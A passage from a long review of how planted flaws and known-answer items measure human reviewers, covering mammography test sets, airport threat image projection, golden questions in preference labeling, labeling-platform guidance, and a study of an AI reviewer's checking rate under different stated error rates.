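| 4 | 30 | 33% | 15 | −0.51 (−0.81 to 0.00) | −0.51 |

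Combining the two harder sets with 15 cancers gives a correlation of 0.46 (interval 0.16 to 0.69). Combining the two sets with 30 cancers gives −0.28 (interval −0.60 to 0.12). Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that a test reflects clinical performance better when it has fewer cancers and they are hard to detect.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is thin. With cancers-only scoring, the combined correlations are 0.21 for all three sets with 15 cancers and −0.13 for the sets with 30, a difference that chance could easily produce. Difficulty also matters. The easier set with 15 cancers did no better than the sets with 30 as a group, presumably because cancers that nearly everyone catches can't separate good readers from weak ones. But the set with 30 cancers and more subtle ones did worst of all, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. Miglioretti and colleagues say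 they have no clear explanation for why lower prevalence would help. Both kinds of set also had far more cancers than the radiologists' ordinary work, at 14% or 28% of cases compared with about 0.5%.

Chance in the scores also pulls these correlations toward zero. A score's reliability is the share of its variation between people that reflects real differences. If the test has reliability $R_1$ and the clinical record has reliability $R_2$, the correlation one can expect to observe is

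$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

For the first four sets, each radiologist's clinical sensitivity was estimated from an average of 26 cancers, and for some radiologists from only ten. If half of the variation in each score were real, even a test that ranked people perfectly would show a correlation of only about 0.5, so a correlation of 0.46 could reflect quite good validity. But random variation cannot explain the poor results for the sets with 30 cancers, because more cancers should make a test more reliable.

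A much larger comparison suggests that dense tests carry some information about individuals. Chen, James and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography in a test-set based assessment scheme*, studied 536 readers in England's screening program, where two people read each mammogram. They counted a clinical miss when the first reader passed a cancer that the second reader caught. These misses had a correlation of 0.23 with misses on the program's regular test sets, in which roughly a third of the cases are cancers. With so many readers, the correlation is very unlikely to be chance, but test scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in clinical misses. Chen and colleagues' claim that the test accurately reflects real-life performance is therefore too strong. The scores might help a manager decide whose work to check first, but they would be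 a poor basis for removing anyone.

A smaller result in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* looks more encouraging. The test sensitivity of 41 readers correlated at 0.69 with the change in their cancer detection rate around the year they first took part. However, their specificity (the share of cancer-free cases read as cancer-free) correlated at −0.53 with that change. Readers whose detection rate rose more therefore tended to raise more false alarms on the test, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater readiness to report cancer.

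### Planted cancers as a way to keep readers alert

Some researchers hoped that planting cancers would help radiologists catch natural ones, as well as measure their performance. If rarity causes misses, the extra cancers might keep radiologists alert. The radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope describes this proposal in its account of *Assessing the effect of a true-positive recall case in screening mammography*, an experiment by Lewis, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2014).

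Eight breast radiologists read two sets of 40 cases. One set had four cancers, and the other had six, including two easy ones that came three and five cases before a subtle cancer. Average sensitivity was 94% without the easy cancers and 88% with them, and specificity was 63% and 60%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. With eight radiologists and four cancers, 94% is 30 catches out of 32, so a few readings could account for the drop. The radiologists also read both sets within a short time, so they may have remembered some cases.

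In a second experiment, 16 radiologists read a version in which the easy cancers came immediately before the subtle ones, and their performance did not differ significantly between the first and second halves. Lewis and colleagues found no evidence that the easy cancers affected detection of harder ones, but they warn that inserting cancers as an audit tool might reduce performance. The warning goes further than their results, which are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

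*Priming cases disturb visual search patterns in screening mammography* (Lewis, Reed and colleagues, 2015) found a little more evidence of harm by tracking the eyes of four radiologists during a similar test. Sensitivity and specificity again did not change significantly, but after the easy cancers the radiologists' eyes rested on fewer points in the later cancer cases. They had not looked at the cancer in 75% of misses in the set with added cancers, compared with 25% in the set without. Four readers and a handful of cancers are too few to establish an effect, but a less thorough search is the opposite of what planting cancers was supposed to achieve.

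Becker and colleagues, by contrast, found a benefit from scattering extra letters through a search task, but their students got feedback after each planted letter and improved only on the kind planted. Easy cancers might likewise encourage radiologists to look for obvious signs, which would not help them find subtle ones. The results may also be weak because prevalence was already 10% before Lewis and colleagues added the easy cancers and 15% afterward, so the study was unlikely to reveal any benefit of making very rare cancers less rare.

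## Fictional threats projected into 1 to 4% of airport bags

Each radiologist in the mammography clinic saw fewer than four planted cancers in nine months, far too few to assess one person. Airport security screeners can see several hundred planted threats a year because software automatically adds them to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. This technique, threat image projection (TIP), shows what a tester can learn about individuals by planting flaws sparsely but continually.

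### How a fictional threat gets into a real bag

A TIP system has a library of prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items. While a screener inspects cabin bags, the software occasionally picks one of these images at random and merges it into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, at a random position. Airports generally do this for 1 to 4% of bags, which is their seeding rate.

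A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the software projected it. If it did, the screener inspects the same bag again without the projection. If it didn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe another message that appears when a screener has not reported a projected threat within a set time. Screeners therefore learn about their misses, whereas the radiologists heard only about planted cases they had tried to report.

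The system records a hit or a miss for each projected threat, and the airport calculates each screener's hit rate. According to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, EU rules require extra training for screeners who fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

Airports also use projection to improve detection. Passengers almost never carry bombs, so a screener might otherwise work for years without seeing one. Projected threats make targets less rare and provide regular feedback, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. They may not weaken it much, since volunteers in laboratory baggage searches still missed nearly half of the weapons at 2% prevalence. None of the airport studies described here compared screeners who had projection with screeners who didn't, so the size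 of any benefit is unclear.

Airports project threats all the time, so they test screeners at the same prevalence that screeners always work with. If a developer plants flaws for a month and then stops, flaws become rarer and raters may miss more of them than they did during the test. But permanent planting can also create bad habits. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through projection may assume that a bag is safe once they learn that it has no projected threat. Similarly, a rater who reports a natural error and learns that nobody planted it might conclude that it was not an error.

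### How many threats it takes to tell screeners apart

Buser and colleagues analyzed data on 1,199,838 projected threats and 728 screeners from cabin-baggage checkpoints at one European airport, from July 2015 to June 2019. The airport projected threats into 2.9% of bags. A screener saw an average of 345 projected threats per half-year, the period over which airports often total the scores. At that rate, 345 threats correspond to about 11,900 bags.

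Some of the difference between two screeners' hit rates is luck, since one may get easier threats. Buser and colleagues used the split-half method to estimate the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation that is not luck. This method divides each person's results into two sets, calculates a score for each set and correlates the two scores across people. If the scores mostly reflect skill, people who do well on one set will also do well on the other.

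To keep the sets comparable, they sorted each screener's threats by date, paired neighboring ones and randomly assigned one threat from each pair to each set. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the correlations.

A split-half correlation describes a test with only half as many items as the full one, so it is too low for the full test. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this, and it also predicts the reliability of a test of any other length:

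$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}.$$

Here $r$ is the reliability of the original test and $k$ is how many times longer the new one is. In the first half-year, 93 threats gave a reliability of 0.7. Doubling that to 186 threats would give $1.4/1.7$, or about 0.82. Reaching 0.9 requires a test about 3.9 times as long as the original, or roughly 359 threats. Buser and colleagues' figure is 357, and the difference comes from rounding.

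The formula assumes that the added items measure the same skill as the original ones. That assumption was doubtful for projected threats, which vary widely in difficulty, but the formula's predictions closely matched the reliabilities that Buser and colleagues measured directly with 5 to 50 threats in each set. Their larger figures are extrapolations far beyond that range.

Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for the person, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The table shows how many threats each reliability level required in the first and last half-years of the data, and how many half-years a screener would need to see that many at 11,900 bags per half-year.

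| Reliability | Data from | Threats needed | Half-years at 1% | Half-years at 2.9% | Half-years at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | First half-year | 93 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | Eighth half-year | 189 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | First half-year | 159 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | Eighth half-year | 324 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | First half-year | 357 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | Eighth half-year | 728 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

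At a 1% seeding rate, the most demanding case would take three years, and the score would partly reflect skills that the screener has since lost or improved. At 4%, it would take about nine months. These times assume that the seeding rate doesn't affect hit rates. But more frequent threats might make all screeners more alert and bring their scores closer together, so a higher rate could save less time than the table suggests.

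Many screeners also saw fewer threats than the average. In the first half-year, 16% saw too few for a reliability of 0.7 and 52% too few for 0.9. By the eighth half-year, more screeners were spending part of their time on other work or on equipment outside the study, and the average had fallen to just under 200 threats. As a result, 53% saw too few for 0.7, 82% saw too few for 0.8, and nobody saw enough for 0.9. If the airport had used that half-year's scores to decide who needed retraining, most of the scores would have been less reliable than the recommended standard.

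Scores are less reliable over shorter periods. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a policy at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport screening. The policy requires managers to check projection scores every month and order remedial training for anyone below a target. If American screeners saw projected threats at the European airport's average pace, they would see about 58 a month. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, monthly scores would then have a reliability of about 0.59 using data from the first half-year and 0.42 using data from the eighth, so a good deal of the variation between them would be due to chance.

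### Why the last half-year took twice as many

The number of threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 because the screeners' scores had become too similar. Their average hit rate increased over the four years and was below 90% only in the first five half-years. As more screeners approached the maximum score, there was less room for differences between them, which psychologists call a ceiling effect.

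The ceiling reduced the random error in each score too, but it reduced the real differences by more. If the software picks threats at random and each result is independent, the number of threats needed for a reliability of $R$ is

$$n = \frac{R}{1-R} \cdot \frac{\mu(1-\mu) - \tau^2}{\tau^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average true hit rate and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true hit rates between screeners. Suppose that screeners average 85% with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. A reliability of 0.7 then takes about 96 threats. If the average rises to 92% and the standard deviation shrinks to 3 points, it takes about 188. Those inputs are only illustrative, but the results are close to what Buser and colleagues found at the start and end of their data.

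In the same example, the margin of error on one person's hit rate after 100 threats falls from about 7 points to about 5. The airport would know each screener's hit rate more precisely but find it harder to say who was better. If the screeners were all equally skilled, reliability would be zero however many threats the airport projected. That would not matter to a developer who only wanted the team's miss rate, but any ranking of the raters would be meaningless.

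For the same reason, a tester of AI raters can't simply adopt the figure of about 100 that Buser and colleagues suggest for a reliability of 0.7. If raters catch 70% of planted flaws on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between raters, the formula gives only 47. If they all catch nearly every flaw, it could give several hundred.

Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest threats when the average hit rate nears 90%. According to GAO, the TSA may replace images that screeners identify very accurately and re-examine those they often miss, in case they are unrealistically hard. These changes make rankings more reliable, but they also make the average score depend on which threats the airport chose to keep. If hit rates fall after the image library changes, the reason might only be that the new threats are harder.

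### Better screeners or a familiar library

The rise in hit rates may have been a real improvement, since the screeners gained experience and training, and the airport may have become better at selecting staff. But the screeners may also have become familiar with the threats in the library. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations with their data.

Screeners could have learned what particular guns or bombs in the image libraries looked like. The airport had two libraries, each with about 1,000 images showing roughly 250 objects from four angles, and replaced at least 10% of the images each year. A screener who stayed for all four years and saw 345 threats per half-year would have seen about 2,760 projections. If no images had been replaced, that screener would have seen each image once or twice and each object five or six times, on average. Screeners are unlikely to have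 memorized whole pictures, because the software put the object in a different bag each time.

A higher seeding rate makes this happen faster. At 4%, the same screener would have seen each object seven or eight times, and at 1% about twice. A tester who plants more flaws therefore has to write more distinct ones or accept that raters will learn to recognize the old ones.

An airport could test for familiarity by adding new threats, chosen the same way as the old ones, and comparing hit rates on the two groups. If screeners found the old threats more often, familiarity would be the likely reason. Tests with real objects could also help, since a genuine improvement should carry over to them, but the airport ran only about 150 usable tests in each half-year. The margin of error on a detection rate from that many tests is nearly 7 percentage points, so a modest improvement would be hard to distinguish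 from chance.

### An easy library and a harder one

Hofer and Schwaninger had found a more severe ceiling effect two decades earlier. They followed 333 screeners of cabin bags for seven months, while the system projected threats from a standard library into one bag in 50. The screeners had already worked with the same library for several weeks, and their hit rates were very high from the start. The correlation between screeners' hit rates on odd-numbered days and their hit rates on even-numbered days was 0.19 with one month of data and only 0.33 with seven.

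They also followed 74 screeners of checked baggage for 16 months, using harder test images and showing one for every 30 bags. These screeners had lower hit rates that varied much more from person to person. The correlation between their hit rates on odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

The higher rate explains little of this contrast. Correcting for the split of the data into two halves with the Spearman–Brown formula raises the seven-month cabin figure from 0.33 to about 0.50. Increasing the rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 would then raise it to only about 0.62. The checked-baggage screeners may even have seen fewer threats per bag than the cabin screeners. Half of their test images showed harmless bags, so if the ratio of 1 in 30 included those images, only about 1 bag in 60 was a planted threat.

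Difficulty is a more likely explanation, but the two systems also made their images differently. Cabin screeners can see the passengers and their luggage, so the software has to project a threat into whatever bag is on the belt. One screener may get a gun in a nearly empty tray while another gets the same gun behind a laptop. Checked-baggage screeners usually work out of sight of passengers, so the system can show them complete images prepared in advance. Police experts chose 64 bombs for these images, and each bomb appeared in eight bags of different difficulty. Preparing the images removed much of the luck from the scores.

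A planted flaw in an AI output is closer to one of these prepared images, because the tester writes it into a particular output and can check it beforehand. The tester can also give every rater the same items, so that nobody scores well just because they got easier ones. Using the same items helps in ranking raters but is a poor way to estimate the team's miss rate, which requires as many different flaws as possible.

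The harmless images also allowed the airport to measure false alarms, which is difficult with cabin bags. When a cabin screener stops a bag that has no projected threat, the system can't distinguish a mistake from a correct report of a real knife or a bottle of liquid. Across the 333 cabin screeners, the estimated share of such bags stopped ranged from 0 to 19%. Some screeners evidently had a much looser decision criterion than others. A ranking by hit rate alone would favor those with looser criteria, because hit rate does not separate criterion from skill, as Buser (2023) points out in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

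### Projected threats compared with smuggled ones

Buser and colleagues compared projection scores with covert tests to find out whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. The airport had recruited auditors to carry real prohibited objects through security, and the comparison used 1,184 tests in which the object was in a cabin bag. The screeners found 79% of these objects. They found a larger share of the projected threats, about 90% or more by the last half-years, so they missed real objects roughly twice as often as they missed projected threats in those later periods.

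The scores still helped to predict who would find the real objects. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's hit rate on projected threats multiplied the odds of finding the object by about 1.46, after adjusting for the type of object, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and test difficulty. If an average screener finds 79% of objects, a screener one standard deviation better on projected threats would find about 85%, while one who is one standard deviation worse would find about 72% and miss nearly twice as many as the better screener.

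The airport could not have ranked individuals using covert tests alone, because the average screener in the comparison had only two or three of them in four years. The same screener had more than 1,000 projected threats. Each score combined threats from the six months before a covert test with threats from the six months after it, so the comparison does not show how well an airport could use past scores to predict future test results. Both measures also favor people who stop a lot of bags, so some of the agreement between them may reflect how readily screeners stop bags rather than how well they spot threats. This bias is a bigger problem in AI training, where false reports of flaws become bad data, than at an airport, where stopping too many bags mainly causes delays. Mitroff and others had earlier found a correlation of 0.31 between the two measures in one dataset and none in another.

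Projected threats may be easier to spot than real ones partly because some of them look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threats from a European airport. In 24% of the images, the threat seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle to the things around it. In 26%, the scene was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems. The rate was 65% when the software had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for bags.

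The same researchers later measured how much the artificial appearance helped. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners searched the same images with and without the projected threats. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but unlikely places did not. The researchers calculated that without the odd angles, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%, a small part of the difference between projected and smuggled threats. The effect could be larger in ordinary work, because a quarter of the images in the experiment contained a threat, and screeners who expect few threats may search less thoroughly and rely more on what looks out of place.

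How the auditors hid the objects probably matters more. The odds of finding an object in the hardest covert tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest, so a different mix of tests would have produced a figure well above or below 79%. Covert tests can also be too easy. GAO reports that in 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat, at 40 airports, the kind of covert test that local staff had been running, and screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. TSA officials already suspected that local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret, and some airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognize. If screeners at the European airport also recognized some of the auditors, they would find fewer than 79% of similar objects carried by strangers.

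### Ranking people and estimating what they miss

A projection score can therefore rank screeners usefully and still exaggerate how many real threats they find. As with dense tests, the ranking suffers only when some screeners' scores are inflated more than others', for example if a few have learned the library's objects or become good at spotting artificial images. The covert tests suggest that this had not happened enough to make the ranking useless. They do not show that a screener who finds 90% of projected threats would find 90% of real ones, and Buser and colleagues explicitly advise against assuming so.

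Projecting more threats would not solve this problem. The airport recorded about 150,000 of them in an average half-year, enough to measure the screeners' average hit rate on its library to within about 0.2 percentage points. The difference between that average and the covert test result was many times larger. A developer could likewise use planted flaws to decide whose work to check first, but would need a separate sample of natural errors to learn what share of them the raters miss.

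## Known-answer comparisons mixed into preference rating

Airports can score their screeners because a bag either contains a projected threat or doesn't. When people compare two answers from a language model, there is often no single correct choice, but a company can mix in a few comparisons that have one. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study how to choose these comparisons, and how raters behave when a bonus depends on them, in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*.

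### Comparisons with no right answer

One of their examples is a pair of short histories of the bed. Both run from simple ancient platforms to the modern mattress, and neither is clearly better, so a company could not fairly penalize a rater for choosing either one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a project to label preference data, reports that even trained annotators kept finding pairs they could not confidently judge.

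People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So the "correct" answer to a test item can depend on which people the company asked.

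An item that divides people also reveals little about effort. In the simplest model that Liu and colleagues use, a rater reads carefully on a share $\theta$ of comparisons and guesses on the rest. If a share $p$ of careful readers prefer response A, the rater picks A with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \theta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

When careful raters split evenly on a comparison ($p = 1/2$), their answers can't be distinguished from random clicking, so the comparison gives no information about $\theta$, the share of the time a rater is careful. For a rater who is careful 80% of the time, estimating $\theta$ to within 10 percentage points would take about 2,150 comparisons on which careful raters split 70 to 30, but only about 154 on which they split 99 to 1.

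### Letting a reward model choose the items

Liu and colleagues find known-answer comparisons with an existing reward model. They run the model on unrated pairs and use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn each gap in reward into a probability that people would prefer one response. The pairs with probabilities closest to 0 or 1 become the test items. Both items in their experiment had a probability above 0.9999, meaning a reward gap of more than 9.2. Test items chosen this way look like the rest of the work because they come from the ordinary queue, which matters because raters who could spot them could save their effort for them.

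To check the method, Liu and colleagues compared a reward model's predictions with the labels in six preference datasets. In most of them, the predictions matched more than 90% of the labels for the tenth of comparisons where the model was most certain. The answer key could still contain mistakes, which would cost careful raters their bonus, so Liu and colleagues suggest having experts screen the candidate comparisons.

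These items are easy because a reward model predicts a preference with near certainty only when one response is much better in ways the model has learned to detect. A rater who picks the worse response probably didn't read the pair properly, but one who picks the better response could still miss a wrong dose in a well-written medical answer. Known-answer items of this kind therefore test attention and provide little evidence of how often raters miss subtle flaws.

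The method may also hide errors that raters miss as a group. If raters tend to overlook invented citations, a reward model trained on their choices may fail to penalize them. Comparisons where an invented citation determines the correct answer would then rarely become test items, or would do so with the wrong answer marked as correct.

A tester who plants a flaw knows about the error without relying on anyone's past judgment. If the tester changes one figure in a sound answer, the original is better even if the change is hard to spot. But two nearly identical answers would look odd in a queue where the responses usually differ throughout. The tester could instead put the flaw into one of two separately written responses and ask raters to report errors as well as choose. The choice alone would not show whether a rater noticed the error, since a rater might notice it and still prefer the flawed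 response for other reasons.

### A bonus for passing the test

Liu and colleagues analyze the payment scheme with a principal–agent model, which economists use when one party pays another for work that it cannot fully observe. The model has four steps:

1. The company announces a base payment, a bonus and a pass mark.
2. The rater, knowing the terms, decides how much effort to make. Each extra bit of effort costs the rater at least as much as the last.
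3. The company sees only the rater's answers to $n$ test items. It estimates the rater's effort from them and pays the bonus if the estimate reaches the pass mark.
4. The company uses all of the rater's work, whose value depends on the effort that the rater actually made.

The model assumes that raters dislike risk. If hard-working raters sometimes lose the bonus through bad luck, the company has to offer more money to keep them. It therefore wants a test whose result depends as little as possible on luck. The variance of the pass-or-fail outcome measures how much the result depends on luck.

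Ordinary statistics suggests that a longer test solves this quickly. For a rater whose effort is fixed at a level above the pass mark, the variance falls exponentially as $n$ grows. Liu and colleagues prove that when raters adjust their effort, the best the company can generally achieve is a variance that falls in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}.$$

A longer test helps much less here because the rater benefits from its precision too. On a short test, a sensible rater works hard enough to expect a score well above the pass mark, in case of bad luck. A longer test makes bad luck less likely, so the rater can ease off toward the pass mark until some risk of failing returns. The company can raise the pass mark to keep effort at the level it wants, but the rater will still be only just above the new mark.

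The mathematics is simplest when each test answer gives a score that varies around the rater's effort $\theta$ with a standard deviation of 1. With a bonus of $W$ and a pass mark of $\tau$, a little more effort raises the expected bonus at the rate

$$W\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\; e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2}.$$

The rater adds effort until the reward for adding more equals the cost. As $n$ grows, the exponential term drives that reward toward zero at any fixed distance above the pass mark, so it is only worth staying slightly above the mark. The values in the table are for a bonus of about 2.5 times the cost of one more unit of effort.

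| Test items | Margin above the pass mark | Chance of failing | Chance of failing if the margin stayed at 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.36 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

Sixteen times as many items make an unlucky failure only about five times less likely.

This result concerns the cost of motivating people, and a longer test still measures them more precisely. A companion paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *How Humans Help LLMs*, treats the two questions separately. It measures how far the company's payoff falls short of what the company would earn if it could observe quality directly. With a pass-or-fail bonus, the shortfall shrinks at the same slow rate of $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, but if pay rises in proportion to the average score, it shrinks as $1/n$. Going from 25 items to 100 then divides the shortfall by about 4 instead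 of 2.4. A company that wants more effort might do better to change how it pays than to plant more test items, though according to Liu and colleagues, proportional pay gives the company less control over how much effort each rater makes.

The slow rate also depends on raters being able to adjust their effort slightly. *How Humans Help LLMs* contrasts this with earlier work in which people choose among a few separate levels of effort, such as reading carefully or guessing. In that setting, the shortfall from a pass-or-fail bonus shrinks exponentially because nobody can ease off slightly. Real raters can skim a little faster or check one citation fewer, so the model with gradual effort seems closer to their work.

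Easy test items make the drift toward the pass mark more worrying. If the items contain only blatant differences, raters can pass with just enough effort to notice those. Raters who can't tell which comparisons are tests must apply that much effort to every comparison, but the bonus doesn't reward them for looking harder. Planting more items of the same kind would not change this.

The model also leaves out two things that matter for a seeding rate. It assumes raters differ only in effort, although two people may work equally hard and find different numbers of flaws. It also assumes the number of test items affects raters only through the bonus, so it can't account for the possibility that a higher prevalence of flaws could loosen their decision criterion, as it did in the laboratory searches.

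### Two test items for each of 90 raters

Liu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 90 people recruited on Prolific, a site for paid study participants. Each person saw nine pairs of responses to questions such as how to smuggle weapons through customs, and picked the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine pairs (22%) were known-answer items. Anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment, and Liu and colleagues disclosed in the task description that there would be a check.

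For 45 people, the two test pairs were realistic ones chosen by the reward model. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys. Liu and colleagues compared the two groups' accuracy on the other seven pairs, using the dataset's existing labels as the correct answers.

| Type of known-answer item | Accuracy on the other pairs, both items right | Accuracy on the other pairs, at least one wrong | Gap |
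|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Openly instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that realistic items are better at picking out careful raters. That is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. The observed difference between the two gaps is 4 points, and its standard error would be about 5 points even if each group had split evenly between people who passed and people who failed, and every answer were independent.

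The instructed items also sometimes contradicted the task, because the company-style instruction named a response at random. In one pair, it told people to select a response explaining how to make a former partner feel bad on social media, although they were supposed to choose the safer one. A rater who judged that pair on its merits would have failed the test. Realistic items avoid this problem because raters pass them by doing the task well.

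The other seven pairs were also fairly clear-cut, because Liu and colleagues had kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the labeled answer a probability above 0.9. The experiment therefore shows that people who got two very easy comparisons right also tended to get other easy ones right, but not whether they would have found subtle flaws. Everyone worked for the same bonus and saw the same number of test items, so the results cannot show whether the tests increased effort or how effort changes with $n$.

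Two items provide very little information about one person. Someone guessing at random has a 25% chance of getting both right, and a rater who reads half of the pairs and guesses on the rest has a 56% chance. After two correct answers, the 95% interval for a person's accuracy on similar items runs from 34% to 100%.

Screening with the same two items can still improve a group of raters. Suppose that 20% of raters guess on everything and the others get each item right 97% of the time. Only about 6% of those who pass would be guessers. But if a company dismissed everyone who failed, about a quarter of those dismissed would be careful raters who slipped once.

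Requiring a perfect score is harsher on longer tests. A rater with 97% accuracy would have a 22% chance of getting all 50 items right on a 50-item test. Longer tests therefore need a pass mark below 100%, which lets raters' effort drift again.

### Pool size and platform guidance

Liu and colleagues recommend a set of a few tens to a hundred known-answer items, far more than the two in their own experiment. When testers reuse a small set, raters can come to recognize the items, and the same problem may have inflated airport screeners' scores on projected threats.

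How long the pool lasts depends on both its size and the share of a rater's work it takes up. If no rater sees the same item twice, 100 items last a rater 10,000 reviews at a rate of 1%, 1,000 at 10%, and about 450 at the 22% used in the experiment.

Several companies that run labeling platforms or sell labeling software publish advice on how many test items to prepare and how often to use them. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 items per job, and each contributor sees an item only once. One item appears on each page of work by default, according to Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings*. Scale AI's *Production Workflow* suggests starting a project with at least 30 items and adding new ones every week. CVAT's *Automated QA, Review & Honeypots*, written for image labeling, advises experts to check 5 to 15% of the data, or about 30% of a very small set. Toloka's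 *control tasks share*, last updated in 2023, gives the highest share, rating anything below 30% as low, and notes that more test items raise the cost.

The shares differ partly because the platforms use test items for different purposes. CVAT mainly estimates the quality of a whole dataset, for which a hundred checked images may be enough. Toloka uses the answers to decide whether each person may continue, so everyone needs to see test items early. In an example from Toloka, the platform first scores a person after seven items and blocks anyone below 75%. A rater who is right 85% of the time would have a 28% chance of being blocked at that first check, while one who is right 60% of the time would have a 16% chance of passing.

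CVAT's *Quality Control for Annotation* is similarly optimistic about smaller tests, suggesting about 20 labeled objects to verify an accuracy of around 80%. If a person labels 16 of the 20 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 58% to 92%. A test of that size can expose someone who is clicking at random, but it cannot separate a good rater from a mediocre one. For someone with 90% accuracy who answered all of Appen's 50 to 100 items, the margin of error would be about 8 points with 50 items and 6 points with 100.

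Scale AI recommends test items that are harder than ordinary tasks and warns that very high scores may mean the items are too easy. Liu and colleagues' reward-model method instead picks the easiest comparisons available. Much of this conflict disappears when a task has definite answers, because an expert can verify a difficult item. But difficult preference comparisons are often just ones on which reasonable people disagree. Appen handles mild disagreement by letting a test item have several acceptable answers, though each added answer also makes guessing easier.

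Advice on balancing the correct answers matters more for the prevalence of flaws. Appen recommends equal numbers of test items with "yes" and "no" as the correct answer. In a comparison, the better response can be on the left in half of the items without doing any harm. But if raters are asked whether an output contains a flaw, half of the test items would have to be flawed. If 1% of ordinary outputs are flawed and test items make up 10% of the work, prevalence would rise to about 6%. With Toloka's 30% share of test items, it would rise to about 16%, which could change how readily raters report flaws.

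CVAT's random sampling has the opposite problem because it keeps flaws at their natural rate. If 1% of items were flawed, a rater who approved everything would score about 99%.

Platforms also differ in whether they tell raters the result. Appen normally explains the correct answer to raters who get a test item wrong, which helps train them but also reveals that the item was a test. Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* describes a setting that hides both the answer and that the item was a test, but raters then miss that training.

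### An AI reviewer that expects errors

Known-answer items may also affect raters' effort by changing how common errors seem. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested a related idea on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short financial briefs containing nine figures each and could look up the source of any figure. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an undetected error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

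The reviewer checked more when Lijo told it that errors were more common, but it rarely checked just a few figures. At a stated rate of 2%, it looked nothing up in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upward it did so in all of them. Lijo also ran 40 reviews in which the true rate was 30% but the rate given in the reviewer's instructions was 3%. The reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average than when it knew the true rate, and it missed errors in 9 of the 12 briefs that had one (75%). Errors therefore got through in 22.5% of all the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

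This experiment tested one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so it is not evidence about human raters. People have no such list of costs, and the laboratory searches suggest that their behavior shifts gradually as prevalence changes. The instructions also told the model the error rate, so the experiment does not show that planting errors alone would make it check more. But a developer who tests an AI reviewer at a high seeding rate, and tells it that rate, could find a miss rate near zero even if the reviewer checks almost nothing in ordinary use.

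## A labelling platform that varied how often its test images were positive

Platforms that follow Appen's advice to balance the correct answers can rarely check how this affects the rest of the work, because they don't know the correct answers to the ordinary items. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran an experiment in which they knew those answers. They ran it on DiagnosUs, a Centaur Labs app where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs.

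### The same work with two different tests

The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells in photographs were blasts, which are abnormal cells associated with acute leukemia. One-third of the images were known-answer items. The app told participants the correct answer after each of these, and only these images counted toward the leaderboard. The other two-thirds stood in for the unlabeled images whose labels a platform would keep. Participants got no feedback on them, but the researchers had the correct answers, so they could count the errors.

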